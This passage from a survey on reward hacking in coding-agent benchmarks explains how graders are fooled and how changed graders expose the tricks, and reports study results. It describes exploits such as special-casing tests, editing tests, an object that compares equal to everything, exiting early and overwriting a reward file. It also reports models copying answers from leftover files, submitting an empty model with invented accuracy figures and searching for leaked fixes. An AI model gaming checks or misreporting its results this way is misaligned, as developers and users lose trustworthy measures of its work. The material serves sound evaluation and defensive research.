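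Zhang's results fit the first column, since 13 problems were among the 20 largest sources of wrong passes in all five runs of the main model. The Qwen3-4B runs fit the second column, since an exploit that was almost absent before training became dominant after a delay that varied with the seed. Both accounts predict that the same exploit will appear in several runs, so a researcher has to compare the hack fraction before and after training to tell them apart.

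The wide spread in the multiplication experiment is weaker evidence about repeated runs than it appears. Each seed produced a new base model and a new choice of wrong numbers. The main version of the training calculated every update exactly, without sampling, so the spread from 0.02 to 0.56 must have come from those starting conditions. Ten runs from a single base model might have varied much less.

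## Changing the grader: the check that exposes these exploits

Repeated runs can show how often a model learns or attempts an exploit, but they are a poor way to find out whether a particular submission contains one, because an unchanged grader will pass the same exploit every time. A better check is to keep the submission fixed, change one part of the grader and grade it again. Honest code should still pass, while an exploit should fail if it relied on the part that changed.

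### Five changes and four exploits

Suppose four agents have each submitted a broken `median` and received full marks. The grader runs pytest in the agent's workspace and reads only the exit code. One agent special-cased the visible tests, one edited them, one returned an object that compares equal to everything, and one ended the process during import. The table shows what happens to each submission if we make only one change to the grader.

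| Change | Special-casing | Edited tests | Comparison override | Early exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sampling seed | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Fresh test inputs | Exposed | Depends on the edit | Survives | Survives |
| Restored test files | Survives | Exposed | Survives | Survives |
| Comparison in a separate process | Survives | Depends on who holds the expected values | Exposed | Exposed |
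| Required count of completed tests | Survives | Depends on the edit | Survives | Exposed |

**New sampling seed.** The grader never calls the model, so a new sampling seed can't affect a submission that already exists.

**Fresh test inputs** expose the lookup table but not the always-equal object or the early exit, which pass whatever the inputs are. If an agent changed an expected value from 2.5 to 3, the fresh expected values replace its edit and the code fails. If it weakened the assertion to `is not None`, the code still passes because the new lists are tested with the same weak assertion.

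The number of fresh inputs matters when a function has few possible outputs. Suppose a special-cased `is_leap_year` stores the answers for the years in the visible tests and returns `False` for all others. In every 400 years, 303 are not leap years, so the function is right about 76% of the time. It passes a test of n random years with probability 0.7575ⁿ, which is 6% for ten years and 0.4% for twenty.

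**Restoring the test files** undoes any edit to them, but the other three exploits are in the agent's own code, so it stopped only some of the cheating in *ImpossibleBench*. A settings file that the agent added can also survive the restore.

Some tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks written by experts, instead score a run zero if the agent has changed the repository's own tests, regardless of the quality of its code. This penalty catches edits that restoring the files would silently erase, but it also gives zero to an agent that fixes the bug and harmlessly tidies a test.

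**Comparison in a separate process.** The stricter grader that Hu and colleagues built works this way. In outline, the comparison takes place in a process that the submission can't reach:

```python
def grade(cases, required):
    passed = 0
    for values, expected in cases:
        reply = run_in_other_process(values)  # text, or None
        try:
            passed += json.loads(reply) == expected
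        except (TypeError, ValueError):
            pass
    return 1.0 if passed == required else 0.0
```

The always-equal object and the early exit fail this check, but the lookup table still passes. Editing the tests fails if the second process has its own copy of the expected values, but may work if that process reads them from the agent's workspace.

*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) presents SplitBench, a grading framework built on this separation. SplitBench copies the agent's files into a fresh environment and runs the tests there, but a trusted component outside that environment holds the expected answers and decides the result. It counts a crash, a timeout or malformed output as a wrong answer. When the researchers compared SplitBench with the original graders of two benchmarks, they found one task whose original grader had counted crashed tests as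 passed.

The grader can require a set number of tests to complete. The count falls short if the program exits early or if the agent deleted or skipped a test. This check doesn't detect a changed expected value, a lookup table or an object that compares equal to everything, because every test still completes.

Whether this change works depends on what the grader counts and where it gets the number. If it counts completed tests but still relies on the exit code, a submission can fake that code at shutdown. If it counts lines in a log that the agent's code can write to, the submission can print the missing lines. The `grade` function above avoids both problems by counting correct answers itself.

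No single change exposes all four exploits, but using fresh inputs and comparing outputs in a separate process together expose them all, provided that process also holds the expected values.

### Equivalent problems

Fresh inputs need new expected outputs, which usually come from a reference solution. Without one, a grader can sometimes run the submitted function on an input and a changed version of it, then check that the two results have the expected relationship. If the function computes a median, shuffling the list should leave the result the same, and adding 10 to every number should raise it by 10.

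Shuffling exposes the lookup table for `median`, but a version that sorted each list before looking it up would pass the shuffled tests. Adding 10 to each number would still expose that version, because its table has no entry for 11, 12, 13, 14.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* applied the same idea to its logic puzzles about trains, which models could pass by listing labels instead of finding a rule. Suppose `train0` has a red car and goes east, while `train1` has a blue car and goes west. The ordinary grader accepts both the rule that trains with red cars go east and the answer "`train0` goes east".

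The researchers checked each answer a second time after renaming the trains and cars. An answer that gives a general rule still passes, but one that names `train0` fails because no train has that name any more. Both checks use the same answer, so chance differences between two samples can't explain the failure.

Each model attempted 1,000 puzzles. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini gave 83 answers that passed only the ordinary check. It gave 32 at medium effort and none at low effort. The much weaker GPT-5 nano gave 368, and GPT-5 gave only four. Most of these answers were to the harder puzzles.

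The researchers link the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The eight models they classed as lacking this training produced no shortcuts, though they presumed the classification for OpenAI's models. Two Olmo 3 models that had the training also produced none, but Olmo 3.1, a later version with more of it, produced 13.

A training experiment provides more direct evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with each check as its reward. With the ordinary check, the two scores separated around step 250 and ended about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment had only one run per check and used puzzles rather than code, but the two runs differed only in the grader.

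Renaming can also miss a shortcut, because it doesn't change the cars' colours or lengths. An answer that identified each eastbound train by its exact combination of cars would still pass, though it would be little better than a list of the trains' names.

### A grader built for hostile code

*Multi-step SWE* combines several of these changes in one benchmark. Each of its 69 tasks has 5 to 15 steps, and the agent builds on its own code throughout. The developers assume that this code may contain exploits that take effect when the grader runs it.

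The grader rebuilds the program from source instead of using any compiled file the agent left behind. It runs the program under a restricted user account that cannot read the expected outputs or write the reward. It also stops the agent's remaining processes before computing the reward. The developers added these protections after attacking their own early versions. In one attack, a background process overwrote the reward file with a 1. In another, a program read the expected outputs from disk and passed 62 of 133 cases.

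For tasks that involve speeding up a library, the grader generates new inputs for each grading run. It uses different inputs to check correctness and speed, so a function can't store its answers during one check and reuse them in the other. But in a cryptography task, the grader timed repeated calls on the same inputs, so a function could still store its outputs on the first call and return them on later ones. One function that did this appeared 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The grader now changes the inputs on every timed call.

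Some tasks rely on official test suites that anyone can download, so an agent might know the expected outputs before it starts. The benchmark therefore adds altered versions of these tests. In the tests for the program that executes Ethereum transactions, the benchmark changes details such as account balances, which changes the expected outputs.

The reward is zero if the build fails, if grading takes too long, or if a group of tests runs fewer cases than it declares, so exiting early gets no reward. The tests for a Lua interpreter also include programs that must stop with an error. Without them, an interpreter whose `assert` never failed could run every test program to the end and appear correct.

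The developers tested each new check against the attack that had prompted it and against the reference solutions. These tests show that the check stops a known attack, but unknown ones may remain. BenchJack, for example, found new exploits in benchmarks that had just been patched. The developers also concede that some checks may miss wrong behaviour or reject correct work.

### Measuring the effect of hardening

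Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark measures how much hardening reduces exploits when an honest solution is available. It has four families of tasks, each with six steps. The agent prepares data and trains a model, traces a fault through log files, speeds up a program, or rebuilds a dataset from fragments.

In one task, the agent had to find certain request identifiers in a 50 MB log file. OpenAI's o3 copied the answers from a leftover index. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking script, saw that the script never loaded the trained model, and submitted an empty model file with plausible but invented accuracy figures.

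The table gives the share of evaluations in which each of the 13 models used an exploit. The hard tasks have more data, tighter limits and more hidden checks, but the same opportunities to cheat.

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% |
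| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share an architecture and the same initial training on text. Developers then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's exploit rate was higher in all four task families, by 11.7 to 15.1 percentage points. This fits the theory that reinforcement learning can favour exploits, but the comparison can't isolate its effect because the two models differ in all their later training.

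Thaman then tested four ways of hardening the environment, separately and together.

| Hardening | Exploit rate | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | |
| Vary file names or codes between task instances | 5.2% | 20.0% |
| Verify each intermediate step | 4.4% | 32.3% |
| Remove leftover files that could reveal answers | 4.1% | 36.9% |
| Isolate the grader and parse outputs strictly | 3.8% | 41.5% |
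| All four | 0.8% | 87.7% |

The models solved almost as many tasks with all four measures (82.8%) as with none (83.2%). Varying names and codes was the least effective measure, and it is the one most like the older check of changing an incidental detail. The four separate reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, more than the 6.5 points that could be removed, so the measures must overlap, probably because some exploits were vulnerable to more than one of them.

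Every model's exploit rate rose on the hard tasks, and the average across the 13 models doubled from 4.6% to 9.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 used no exploits on the standard tasks but used some on the hard ones, although neither increase is statistically reliable on its own. The hard tasks left the opportunities to cheat unchanged, so these results suggest that agents look for shortcuts more often when honest work is harder. They don't show that the hardened environment had failed.

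Thaman measures the exploit rate from logs of the agent's actions. A run counts as an exploit if, for example, the agent read the leftover index, even if it also solved the task correctly. Removing that file lowers the rate because the agent can no longer read it, so the 87.7% fall doesn't show that the models became less likely to cheat when an exploit is available.

### Agents that keep looking

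Gui's study distinguishes between whether an exploit is blocked and whether an agent is willing to try it. Gui chose 20 difficult tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, three large open-source projects. The sandbox had no network access and no trace of the official fix. Agents could read the code and propose a solution but couldn't edit anything. Eight models, plus Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline, attempted each task three times.

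Gui counted an attempt as cheating if the agent looked for code added after the task's starting point or for anything containing the answer. The mildest form was searching for later commits on known branches. A more serious form was inspecting the project's stored history for deleted commits, and the most serious was searching the rest of the computer for newer code or hidden tests. Listing the project's full history and remembering the fix from training both counted as honest.

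Nearly every model searched for an existing fix anyway. In one run, DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash guessed that it was in a benchmark and that the fix might still be in the original copy of the project. It searched the history, tried the network and looked for other copies of the source before settling on its own plan. In another, GLM-5.3 Flash remembered that a fix existed and tried to download it, then worked out a solution by analysing the code.

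At least one of the eight models made an attempt on every task but two. One of those two was to correct an email address in a copyright notice, and the other was to add one field to a format description. Attempts were more common on harder tasks, as in Thaman's results. Claude Opus 4.8 made only one flagged search, for installed packages in a task about a build failure, and Gui considers that ordinary engineering.

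Gui recorded which kinds of search each model used across its three runs of a task, so the results don't give an attempt rate per run. Gui suggests that the models learned the habit in training environments that leaked answers. This is plausible, but Gui didn't train any models to test it.

In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) measured attempted and successful cheating separately on 300 SWE-bench-style tasks in nine programming languages. They ran each model three times per task and varied network access and instructions independently. Three language models judged every run. Cheating counted as successful if the agent obtained hidden information that helped it. The last column includes all solved tasks, whether or not the agent cheated.

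| Model | Condition | Attempts | Successes | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Network open | 84.7% | 71.2% | 87.7% |
| | Network closed | 83.3% | 23.9% | 75.1% |
| | Network open, told to work independently | 9.8% | 4.2% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Network open | 90.1% | 79.2% | 89.6% |
| | Network closed | 91.0% | 34.0% | 76.9% |
| | Network open, told to work independently | 13.8% | 8.9% | 76.9% |
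| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Network open | 60.7% | 43.8% | 80.6% |
| | Network closed | 58.7% | 25.2% | 71.2% |
| | Network open, told to work independently | 14.2% | 6.0% | 73.4% |

Closing the network hardly changed how often GLM-5.3-Flash tried to find the answer, but the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 84% to 29%. The instruction mainly made attempts less frequent. Both changes left the model solving about 75% of the tasks, which suggests this is a fairer estimate of its ability than 87.7%.

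Closing the network didn't stop every successful shortcut, partly because Ludwig and colleagues count code the model reconstructs from memory as a shortcut. No change to the sandbox can prevent such reconstruction. Gui treats the same behaviour as honest, so the two studies' results aren't directly comparable.

Blocking an exploit can lower an agent's score by much less than the share of tasks on which the agent used it. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports tests by Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting retrieved the known fix in 63% of the tasks it solved, or about 55% of all tasks. Its score fell only from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor removed the projects' history and restricted internet access. If these restrictions blocked every way to retrieve the fixes, Opus could have solved about three-quarters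 of the copied tasks without copying. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

Given these results, Gui's finding about Opus 4.8 may not hold in other environments. Gui suggests that recent Claude models no longer have the problem, but the same model looked up the official fix online in 57% of Cursor's runs. The two studies used different tasks, instructions and agent software, and Gui's sandbox had no network access. Jain notes that attempts became more common when the instructions told the model to keep working without stopping.

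Researchers can measure this tendency more directly by planting a known flaw and recording when an agent uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) did this in text-based games. Most models cheated more as the games became harder, and explicit bans reduced cheating without eliminating it. A model's response to one flaw poorly predicted its response to another. GPT-5.4 mini never read a hidden file that contained the solution, but it exploited a planted bug in 40% of trajectories. A low rate of attempted test editing may therefore be weak evidence about how often the same agent uses early exits.

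### False alarms and missed exploits

A submission can fail a changed grader without being an exploit. Suppose 2% of passing submissions use special-casing, and 10% of the honest ones have a bug that only fresh inputs reveal. Out of 1,000 submissions, fresh tests will reject the 20 special-cased ones and 98 honest ones, so only 17% of the rejected submissions are exploits. The gap between visible and hidden test results that Zhao and colleagues measured likewise includes many programs that simply combined features badly.

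A separate comparison can also cause false alarms. A correct `median` might return the exact fraction 5/2. Python's `==` treats this as equal to 2.5, so the function passes the ordinary test. But if the grader converts the result to text before comparing it, "5/2" doesn't match "2.5" and the function fails.

Houlamy and colleagues provide some evidence on how often two graders disagree about ordinary work. They converted 180 tasks from Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE to SplitBench without changing what the tests required. Two agents attempted the tasks, and the original grader and SplitBench each scored the same files. The graders agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons (98.7%).

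Five of the 18 disagreements came from the grader that had counted crashed tests as passed. In another 12, the agent had either changed the test files to fit its code or added tests that didn't compile. Some of these agents may have been trying to cheat, but adding a test that doesn't compile looks more like carelessness. The last disagreement involved a program whose result depended on timing. The 98.7% figure excludes seven submissions that SplitBench wrongly refused to grade because they contained links between files.

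To find out why a submission failed, developers can make the changes one at a time. If it fails only when the comparison moves to another process, they should look at what the submission returns and whether it stays running. If it fails only on fresh inputs, the cause could be a bug or a lookup table, and someone has to read the code to tell which. Gabor and colleagues likewise found that held-out tests added little to a language model's review of the code.

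The opposite error occurs when an exploit doesn't depend on anything the developers changed. While converting the tasks, Houlamy and colleagues ran 429 attacks on the graders. The original graders accepted 230, and SplitBench accepted none. The researchers admitted a converted task only after it had rejected all the attacks written for it, so the second result is less impressive than it seems.

They therefore ran a separate test in which an attacking agent could read the grading code but not the expected answers. SplitBench rejected 126 of the 168 attempts that the agent completed (75%). None of the other 42 succeeded through a flaw in SplitBench itself. Most exploited weak tests already in the original benchmark, which accept wrong answers no matter where the comparison runs. The researchers found such tests in at least 34 of the 180 tasks.

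In three cases, the submission produced the expected outputs without the required implementation. One task required the agent to add new statistics to a software library, but the submission passed the calls to another library that already had them. SplitBench checked only the returned values, which were correct.
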